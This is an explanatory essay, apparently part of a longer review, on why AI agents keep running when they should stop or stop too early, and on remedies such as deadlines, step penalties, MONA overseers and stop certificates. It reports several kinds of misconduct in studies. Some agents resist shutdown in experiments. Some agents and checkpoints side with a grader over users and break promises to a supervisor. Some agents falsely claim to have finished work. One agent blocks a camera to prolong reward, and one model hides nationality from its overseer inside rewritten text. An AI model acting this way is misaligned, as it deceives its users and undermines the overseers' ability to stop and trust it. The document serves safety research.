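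The evidence for such cases is limited. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about small weights covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They also think their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder example shows that a trained agent can get stuck this way, but the therapist example is hypothetical.

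One proposed remedy is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy describes a method that scores each clip by its rewards plus the estimated value of its last state, so the algorithm no longer has to treat people's expectations as reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that even a small error could cause the problem.

Another possibility is to reward each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. The best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can't gain by repeating a loop. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others showing that this reward preserves the optimal policies when its values are exact. But agents using learned approximations performed poorly in a set of tasks that had an end.

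### Rewarding steps towards shutdown

The same mistake could make an agent avoid shutdown even when people want it to shut down. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent whose whole purpose is to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful, so people prefer clips that show them, and the learned reward function assigns reward to those steps. The agent may then do better to stay on and keep collecting that reward.

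Suppose an office assistant should close its programs at the end of the day and switch itself off. The learned reward gives 1 for closing a program and 10 for switching off, with nothing afterwards. The assistant can close a program, reopen it without a penalty and close it again, which earns 1 every two steps. After 20 steps it has earned as much as it would have by switching off, and it can keep going. With discounting, repeating this for ever is better than switching off if γ is above about 0.95. If opening a program gave a reward of −1, the rewards for opening and closing would cancel, and the assistant would do best to switch off.

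Marklund and colleagues say that their agent treats self-preservation as an end in itself, whereas in the usual argument about shutdown, staying on is a means to some other goal. Their claim seems too strong, since the agent stays on only to collect rewards for preparing to shut down. They offer the case as an informal illustration, without a theorem or an experiment. The result also depends on the agent being rewarded for shutdown only once. If the objective gave the agent a reward of 10 for every step it was off, switching off would bring more reward than opening and closing programs for ever.

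## Do trained systems go on when they should stop?

The office assistant could earn more by opening and closing the same program for ever than by switching itself off, but it will do so only if training has led it to that policy. Proofs that a learning algorithm reaches an optimal policy commonly assume that the agent tries every action in every state many times. Real training falls far short of that. Suppose the untrained assistant reopens a program it has just closed only once in a billion steps. Over a million steps of training, there is a 99.9% chance that it never does so, in which case the reward for reopening the program cannot shape its behaviour.

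Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the same point with an example about people. Value iteration, a standard way of computing an optimal policy, carries the value of a distant reward back to every state from which the agent could reach it. If people learned this way, everyone would seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Most people don't, because they have never tried the drug and take care not to.

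### Does reward become the goal?

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act on thoughts about the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

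Training selects agents with high rewards, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who aim to pass on as many genes as possible. On this view, the fact that running for ever would maximise a trained agent's return has little effect on its behaviour. If every training run lasted an hour, the agent has learned whatever worked within an hour.

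The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. It concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly from the rewards received, and it allows for weaker, secondary desires for reward. Turner had not yet analysed systems that start out as language models. Broad training is also an exception, because if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, while only the mazes reinforce skill at mazes.

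Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by doing what it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He argued that training should therefore gradually favour the pursuit of reward. He thought limited experience would lead an agent to adopt the task as its goal only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

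Such a match is unlikely when people supply the ratings. Suppose a model that aims for accurate summaries scores 0.90 on average, while one that aims for whatever the rater will like scores 0.92, because raters also like a confident tone. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that if such small differences are always present, a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will reward.

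Steve Byrnes replied to Christiano that reward and task completion usually occur together early in training, so an agent may come to want either or both. If it wants to complete the task and already understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Some training methods also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward than another. Byrnes claims only that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. That is weaker than Turner's claim and easier to defend, but it doesn't settle what any particular system has learned.

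### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

A model that pursues what its developers intend behaves like one that pursues a high score whenever the grader, the automatic process that scores answers in training, rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models had learned about the grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems.

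They made two copies of a model and trained each on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code. Let *R* be the share of answers in a given style, *f*. The measure is

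*R*(grader prefers *f*, users don't) − *R*(users prefer *f*, grader doesn't).

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons the researchers use log-odds instead of percentages, because a habit that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

When the documents described only one party's wishes, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom the models were trying to please. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured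 the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Their choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

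A further experiment tested whether a model would break a promise to finish its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
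| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the right-hand column, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, yet the late checkpoint usually left it undone. This comes close to Turner's test, since the model gave up the task to do what it had learned would earn reward. The result is ambiguous because the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, as Højmark and colleagues suspect, but that would not explain why the gap grew so much during training.

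Training that encourages cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by altering the tests. On one style of code, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was smaller for a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

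These findings make it hard to maintain that reward has no effect on what a model pursues, and they fit Turner's exception for broad training. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. But their measure also counts models that seek approval only to protect some other goal, so it doesn't show that reward has become an end in itself. The evidence of growth over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check.

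Seeking a grader's approval also differs from seeking to run for ever. If a grader scores one finished answer, the reward ends when the model submits it. The late checkpoint tended to finish too soon, and the study did not test whether it preferred longer runs.

### Stopping too late and too early

A language model that keeps going after it should have stopped may value the further reward, or it may be following an instruction to finish the task. It may also be continuing a pattern in the text so far, or misjudging how much work is left. A model that valued continuing would rarely stop too early, while one that misjudged the remaining work could stop too early or too late.

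Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, found that ordinary language models often missed the best point to stop, sometimes stopping too early and sometimes too late. *CaRT* treats each step of reasoning or questioning as a choice between continuing and giving a final answer, and multiplies the answer's reward by γ for every step taken. Suppose a medical model has an 80% chance of a correct diagnosis after six questions and an 82% chance after seven. At γ = 0.95, the seventh question isn't worth asking, since 0.95 × 82% is about 78%. To find the best stopping point, a model has to predict how much further information would help, and earlier work had shown that language models are poor at predicting even their own chance of success.

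A model that simply copies successful conversations may learn the wrong signal, such as stopping once a conversation is long or the last reply sounds confident. Liu and colleagues therefore trained models on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last question had revealed the crucial fact, so the model should stop. In the other, a different last question had left the chance of success below 30%, so it should continue. Each example included a written explanation of the decision. The trained models chose better stopping points and solved more tasks than models with other kinds of fine-tuning. Since the conversations in each pair differ in information but hardly in length, this suggests that the models had lacked a skill that a general push towards shorter answers would not have taught.

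Long reasoning can also persist because nothing discourages it. When Ayoub and colleagues trained a model with discounted rewards, its answers became shorter but no less accurate, so some of the original text was unnecessary. But an undiscounted reward gives long solutions no advantage, so the extra length is not evidence that the model valued going on.

Agents with longer jobs often stop too early. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients, 1,053 runs ended with the work incomplete. In 744 of these (71%), the agent had declared itself finished. Only 219 runs hit the limit of 150 actions, though models differed a good deal, and one called Inkling used all its actions in 54% of its runs. Agents failed mainly because they did not find the route to a solution, which suggests plain error, but we can't tell from early stopping alone whether an agent had given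 up or believed it was done.

Users report agents that run on too long more often than agents that stop too early. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of agent failures. In 15.4% of the reports, an agent kept running or using up resources without making meaningful progress, while in 4.5% it stopped before finishing. These are shares of complaints, not of all the work that agents do. Early stopping may be underreported, because users can overlook it when the agent reports success, whereas a bill for a night of useless computing is hard to miss. One user described an agent that repeatedly tried to stop itself but stayed stuck in a loop, which is hard to explain as a desire to continue.

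Agents may also repeat work after learning that it is complete. *OptionWorld* (2026) simulates the work of a personal assistant over many days. In 33 runs, agents tried to repeat operations that the simulation had already accepted as complete. This happened on 69 tasks, 59 of them Gemini's, and led to 106 rejections. One agent carried out an operation on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and tried it again on days 7, 9 and 13. The repeats achieved nothing, and the most likely explanation is that the agent failed to keep track of what it had done. Forty of the 69 tasks still counted as successes, so a success rate alone would hide the problem.

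### A task that never says when it is done

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studied a task with no natural end. Each of six models could rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was useful. In one condition, the model was told to create a better version of itself and left to define "better". In another, it was told to make itself happier, and in a third, it had no assigned goal and could stop at once. Each model had three runs in each condition, normally with a limit of 20 rounds.

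Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs. Opus usually did so within three rounds and described further changes without evidence of a problem as "dishonest". GPT-4o declared itself finished in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one of its other runs continue past the usual limit, and after 101 rounds it was still adding material such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis. Grok-4 tended to stop when it had no goal or had to make itself happier, but not when it had to improve itself.

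The experiment didn't reward any model for doing another round, so such a reward can't explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. The difference presumably comes from training, which may have taught the models different habits about when work is good enough. Grok-4's results suggest that instructions matter too. An order to improve something, with no standard for success, gives a model that follows instructions little reason to stop. With only three runs per condition, though, the exact percentages are unreliable.

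### False claims of completion

An agent's claim that it has finished is poor evidence that it has. Of 717 final summaries in *BABA-Bench* that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not met every requirement. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading, because the agent claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

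*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the state of the software they were supposed to change. In AppWorld, a collection of tasks with personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Some agents had read information without changing anything and then claimed to be done. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents looked around only briefly before making them. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest rate on another set of tests, 79%, and its written reasoning justified the claim of completion instead of checking it.

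If these systems wanted to keep running, we would expect the opposite. Imitation seems a better explanation, since people's reports usually end with finished work and a model may copy that ending whether or not it fits. Ordinary mistakes may also contribute, but in the file reviews the agent's own record of what it had opened sometimes contradicted its claim, so it did not always lack the information it needed.

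Reward could produce the same behaviour. The language-model judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. If developers used such judges to assign rewards in training, a false claim of success could receive as much reward as a true one in fewer steps. With discounting, the best policy might then be to stop at once and announce success. Pursuing reward can therefore make an agent stop too early as well as too late, depending on what information the grader has.

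The tests of false completion can't distinguish a model that imitates reports from one that tries to please a grader, but the method of Højmark and colleagues could. Researchers would teach one copy of a model that graders check the files, and another copy that graders read only the final summary. If the two copies made false claims equally often, imitation or error would be the better explanation.

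### Too much of a good thing

In long simulations, Pihlakas and Kuriakose asked two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep quantities within a target range. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards as text, and replied with the amounts to consume.

With one quantity to control, both models largely succeeded. With two, they often managed well for dozens of steps and then drove one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to raise its consumption by 5 at almost every turn, from 15 to an eventual 325. By then the quantity was nearly 11,000 above a target of 100, and the model was receiving 325 points for consumption while losing about 110,000 for the excess. It could have stopped adding to the penalty by consuming nothing.

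Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it had to divide ten units per step between two stocks. The reward for adding to a stock fell as the stock grew, and the model lost points if the stocks were unbalanced. Its first few choices were fairly even, but by the eighth step it was putting nine of the ten units into the first stock, and from the eleventh step until the end of the run it put all ten there. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in the second stock. By then it was also losing 460 points a step for the imbalance.

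Neither model was maximising the rewards it saw, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser. If the models were maximising anything, it was a single quantity, at the expense of the reward. The regular increases of 5 look like a model continuing a numerical pattern in its own earlier actions. The researchers list this self-imitation as one possible cause, along with a learned habit of treating more as better, a tendency to add up rewards that don't substitute for one another, and a gradual shift in the model's internal state. Their experiments don't separate these causes. A useful test would be to hide the model's earlier actions, which it doesn't need to play well. If the escalation stopped, imitation would be the most likely cause. If it continued, a habit of maximising would become more plausible.

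They publish examples and raw logs but no overall failure rates, and some runs went well from start to finish. An explicit hint that the two stocks needed balancing improved the results but didn't prevent every failure. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports more hopeful results for long interactions. It measured how far models strayed from their original instructions in rewriting tasks and simulated conversations, and found that the drift levelled off. Reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. The tasks are too different to show that reminders would have kept GPT-4o mini near its target, but they show that models don't always drift further and further from their instructions over a long run.

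### Running a business that has no closing date

A vending machine is a real version of the kiosk, because it can earn money for as long as somebody runs it. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated one. The model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and its score was its net worth at the end.

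The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Yet on average every model stopped making sales before its run was over, although it kept operating. Sonnet's sales lasted for 82% of the run, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's for only 13%.

In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet and wrongly concluded that the business had failed. It announced that the business was closing and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Whenever it did not use a tool, an automatic message told it to continue its mission, and it replied that the business was dead and no mission could continue. A model pursuing further income would have checked the stock again later.

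This failure started with an error and may have grown because the model imitated its own earlier messages. After a similar mistake about a delivery, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to a supplier every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second. Each message resembled a more extreme version of the one before. Lack of memory seems a less likely cause. The day a model's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped, and many models failed well after their memory was full.

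In another variation, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, which bears on the idea that running costs encourage an agent to stop. GPT-4o mini did not sell more. It tended to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day without working towards a sale. Waiting was now free but still earned nothing, so a maximiser would have had the same reason as before to restock the machine.

These results are for models from early 2025 and earlier. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a series of newer business simulations, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. Most of them score an agent mainly by the money it accumulates. Such a score can show that newer agents keep a business going for longer, but it gives little evidence of why they succeed or fail. If a program keeps telling the agent to continue, the run also can't show when the agent would have stopped by itself.

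### After notice of shutdown

In the experiments most often cited as evidence that models resist being switched off, stopping meant leaving a task unfinished. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reports, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

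When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that shutdown would mean deletion and replacement by a more capable system. The result doesn't cover Grok 4, which had resisted the most.

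A model that valued its own survival would have had the most reason to resist when threatened with deletion, yet all three models complied. The same team also removed the conflict between the instructions by requesting shutdown only after the task was complete, and the models always complied. Together, these results suggest that the original resistance came mainly from the instruction to solve the problems rather than from a desire to survive.

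Shutdown is still a concern under that explanation. In the theorems on shutdown, staying on is a means to other ends, as it is for a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems. Such a model could do the same for each new task without any lasting wish to survive. The experiments do count against the idea that these models value their own operation for its own sake, or for the sake of reward after the task.

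Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. The task was harmless, so the results can't show how a model would respond to a shutdown request meant to prevent a catastrophe. The experiments also used only one kind of task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions. But a person who urgently needs to stop an agent may not have time to find the wording that works.

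Changing the wording of an instruction also can't show whether a model shuts down out of obedience or to get a high score. An instruction that puts shutdown first tells a model what its user wants, but it also suggests what a grader would reward, so an obedient model and a score-seeking one would both comply. To tell them apart, researchers could keep the instruction the same and teach one copy of a model that the grader rewards shutting down, and another that it rewards solving every problem. If only the first copy complied, the model's obedience would depend on what it expected the grader to reward.

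## Which changes to an objective give it a workable end?

In the shutdown experiments, Grok 4 stopped reliably only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else. A designer can instead try to build an end point into the objective, so that the agent gets the most reward by stopping at the right time. Upper limits and target ranges often fail to do this, as in the paperclip maker and broom examples, but there are other remedies.

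### A deadline

The simplest remedy is to stop counting reward after a fixed date. An agent with finitely many choices at each step then always has a best policy, which can be found by backward induction. This method finds the best action for the last step, uses that result to find the best action for the step before, and continues back to the start.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a driver stuck behind a queue of cars who gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit in time. Waiting moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of causing a crash that ends the run. Suppose the car otherwise stays where it is, and the exit is one place ahead. The table gives the driver's chance of reaching the exit.

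| Steps left | Wait now | Overtake now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Overtake |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.88 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Wait |

With one step left, overtaking is better. With two left, a driver who waits has an even chance of getting out at once and can still overtake at the last step, so waiting gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Without a deadline or discounting, the driver should always wait, because the queue is certain to move eventually. The deadline ends the run, but it also gives the driver a reason to take a risk at the last step.

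A deadline can also make an agent ignore damage that comes later. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, but the agent loses 1 on every later step in the trap. It should never jump if there is no deadline and no discounting, but with a deadline it should jump on the last step, because it collects the 1 and none of the losses count. The designer could prevent this by subtracting 2 from the agent's reward if it is in the trap at the deadline, but someone would have to estimate the later harm in advance.

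What an agent starts before the deadline may also keep running after it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists things that can still have effects after an agent's process has ended, including scheduled tasks, access credentials, automatic triggers and messages between services. Even an explicit command to stop may not end everything. In a test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect.

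Someone still has to shut the agent down when a deadline in its objective passes. Nothing after the deadline adds to the agent's return, so it has no reason to prefer running or stopping. The deadline must also depend on a clock that the agent can't alter, since an agent with positive rewards would gain by turning the clock back.

### When a time limit is not an end

Researchers usually cut off training runs after a set number of steps. Whether this gives the objective an end depends on how the learning algorithm treats the last step. Many algorithms keep an estimate of each state's value. After a step with reward *r*, they move the estimate for the old state towards

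*r* + γ × (estimated value of the new state).

This use of one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. Suppose a robot can walk for ever, earns 1 per step and has a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so walking is worth 100. A timer cuts off each run after 300 steps. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a terminal state, it gives the state after the last step a value of 0, and the target for that step is 1. If it treats the cut-off as an interruption, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, as for any other step, and the robot learns as if the task went on.

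Pardo and colleagues used the second method to train Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in runs of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Short training runs therefore don't necessarily produce an agent with a short-term objective.

If the limit is a real deadline, the agent needs to see how much time is left. Otherwise a position looks the same with one step left as with 300, and the algorithm averages two very different values. Pardo and colleagues showed this on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and a run lasted three steps. An agent that could see the time left went to the nearest goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed still. An agent without that information headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't reach it in time. A third agent, whose algorithm treated the cut-off as an interruption,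 learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is best when time is unlimited.

When Hopper could see a 300-step deadline, it also learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance, and would have fallen if the run had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish".

Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, distinguishes a true end, which it calls "termination", from a cut-off, which it calls "truncation". Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Gymnasium* (2024) with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car may cross the line so fast that it would crash just afterwards. If the finish is a truncation, the car learns to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued. Older versions of the library sent a single "done" signal for both. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time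 Limits* explains that newer versions send two signals, and that an algorithm should set the next state's value to zero only after a termination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most important detail in implementing such algorithms.

Language-model training often handles cut-offs differently. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the DAPO method excludes any answer cut off by the length limit, so that the model doesn't lose reward for text that was correct up to that point. A softer version subtracts a growing penalty as an answer approaches the limit. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, many good answers were longer than the limit. Excluding cut-off answers discarded most of the data, and the model stopped improving until the developers raised the limit.

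The distinction matters most when a person stops the agent. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor with an emergency stop. In one test they attached no penalty to a stop, so training should have left the lander's existing policy unchanged. But the algorithm treated each stop as a true end, after which the lander could collect no more reward. The lander learned to avoid being stopped above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by treating a stop as a cut-off and still counting the estimated value of the next state. The designer can then choose the penalty for a stop separately. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty at 1 because they wanted the lander to learn from its supervisor's objections.

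### Charging for each step

A penalty for each step makes an agent stop only if it outweighs what the agent expects to gain by continuing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the penalty is too small. The agent's task is to push one box into a hole on a small grid. It receives 1 for the box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. By pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent can keep the run going and push in a second box for another 1. This increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, so the agent blocks the camera.

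Raising the penalty may not help. If each box takes 20 steps, a penalty above 0.05 per step outweighs the reward for the second box, but also for the first. An agent that could end the run at once would then do best to do so. A penalty can separate useful work from useless work only if the useful work earns more reward per step.

Coding agents often keep working after their tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines about 6,000 runs in which coding agents fixed software faults. After its own tests first passed, an agent using the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands. These made up 42% of the cost of such runs with one set of supporting software and 66% with another. With the first set, the agent submitted the solution it already had when the tests passed in at least 80% of these runs.

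Yang and colleagues define an agent's utility as the value of a solved task minus the cost of the work. They tested a rule that stops the agent once the same solution has passed its tests twice. On new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1 percentage point, although the true loss could be more than 2 points. If the loss is 1 point, the rule is worthwhile only when a solved task is worth less than about 23 times the cost of an average run. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early helped because later changes broke more solutions than they repaired.

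Asking the agent whether it had finished did not work. Training it to imitate the rule worked better and cut costs by 30%, with a loss of about 1.2 points. But training it to stop at random moments taught it to give up.

A cost on length can cause the same problem. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a short answer may reflect an easy question or a lazy guess, and a fixed penalty treats both alike. In its experiments, continued pressure removed the model's reasoning faster than the model could maintain the quality of its answers. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a way round this. Its reward for a coding agent charges for length only when the agent has completed the task successfully. A solution of up to *N* tokens earns 1, and a longer one of *n* tokens earns

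1 − α ln(*n*/*N*),

where α sets the size of the charge. At α = 0.1, a solution twice as long as the free allowance earns about 0.93. Failures earn 0 whatever their length, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early.

However, the agent also gains nothing by abandoning a hopeless attempt. Yang and colleagues calculated that a rule with perfect knowledge of the results could save 73% to 90% of the cost, with about half of that saving coming from abandoning runs that never succeed. No real agent has that knowledge, but a penalty that applies only to successes gives it no reason to try to predict failure.

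Long runs may also have a cause that a penalty for length cannot fix. In a training run described in *T1* (2026), a software fault erased most of the agents' memory, so they repeated work they had already completed and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

### Discounting

Lowering the discount factor reduces what an agent can gain by going on. This suits a task with one payment at the end, because finishing sooner earns more, but it suits a steady job less well. The kiosk's owner should sell at once or never, depending on the discount factor, so no discount factor would make her run the kiosk for a year and then stop.

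A lower discount factor also makes an agent worse at work that pays off slowly. For example, if the electricity grid's controller discounts heavily, it maximises its discounted reward by skipping monthly maintenance that would save twice what it costs.

Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually instead of cutting them off, so a large enough reward can still influence the agent from far in the future. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues prefer to count rewards only over a fixed number of steps. Rewards beyond that limit then have no direct influence on the agent's choice, and nearby rewards keep their weight.

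### Short stretches and a far-sighted judge

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), tries to avoid the loss of competence by leaving judgements about the long term to an overseer, who may be a person or a model. At each step, the overseer rates how useful the agent's action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent maximises the sum of this rating and the immediate reward, ignoring rewards from later steps.

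An agent trained with MONA has no reason to prolong its run to collect future reward. If the overseer rates "hand over the finished program" at 1 and "add another feature" at 0.6, and neither action has an immediate reward, the agent hands the program over. An overseer who always rated another feature more highly would keep the agent working indefinitely. When the task ends therefore depends on the overseer's judgement, and the agent still gains by making its current action look better than it is.

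The method prevented cheating in three experiments. In the grid with the camera, ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and let the run end. In another, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program, and was rewarded partly for passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate, more thorough set.

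In the third experiment, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The data were constructed so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text and relied on it when making decisions. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality. But the cheating returned when the overseer produced ratings by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The ratings have to reflect whether an action looks sensible beforehand, not how well it turned out.

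This restriction means that an agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

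A good overseer may be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares the published results for the camera grid with results from overseers that learned to give ratings from examples. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs. With an ideal overseer, the agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, it also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to cheat, so the low rate of cheating doesn't yet show that a learned overseer is safe.

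### Permission to say "finished"

Another option is for an overseer to judge only whether the task is complete. Agents' own claims of success vary widely in accuracy. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents write programs to control robots, GPT-6 Astra judged its own success correctly in 68 of 75 attempts. A Gemini model made 37 explicit claims about its results and wrongly reported success in 19 of them.

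In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) separates an agent's claim to be finished from its permission to stop. To stop, the agent must submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to a record of what its tools returned. A fixed program then checks that the records exist, that they concern the right subject and dates, and that repeating the calculation gives the same answer. The agent has to continue if any check fails, and it can't change the list of requirements.

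Liu tested the method on 48 invented tasks, such as looking up a figure or comparing two periods, and kept 36 of them for the final test. Each came in a correct version and eight faulty ones, such as one with part of the answer missing and one in which the agent cited a record that didn't exist. In the final test, the checker accepted all 36 correct answers and none of the 288 faulty ones. An existing program for deciding when agents may stop accepted 252 of the faulty answers. A language model that read the whole record accepted only 56, but it also rejected half of the correct answers. Liu notes that the faults closely matched what the checker looks for, which favours it.

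A second experiment, with 24 new tasks, let the agents act on the checker's decision. In the main comparison, agents that started with incomplete evidence stopped too early in none of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under the fuller version of the existing program. Agents with the checker also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92, but used an average of 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run.

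The checker can establish only that the records support the answer. If the list of requirements omits something important or the records are false, the checker will approve a bad result. It also creates a new way to go on for ever, because an agent that can never produce the required evidence will always receive the order to continue. Liu's agents had at most four decisions per run, which prevented this.

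The solution is to let an agent stop without claiming success. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that operate devices, does not let an agent claim completion just because it has stopped. The agent must also wait until any actions that could undo the result have finished. An agent that runs out of time still stops, but it reports the task as unfinished.

### A year of software maintenance

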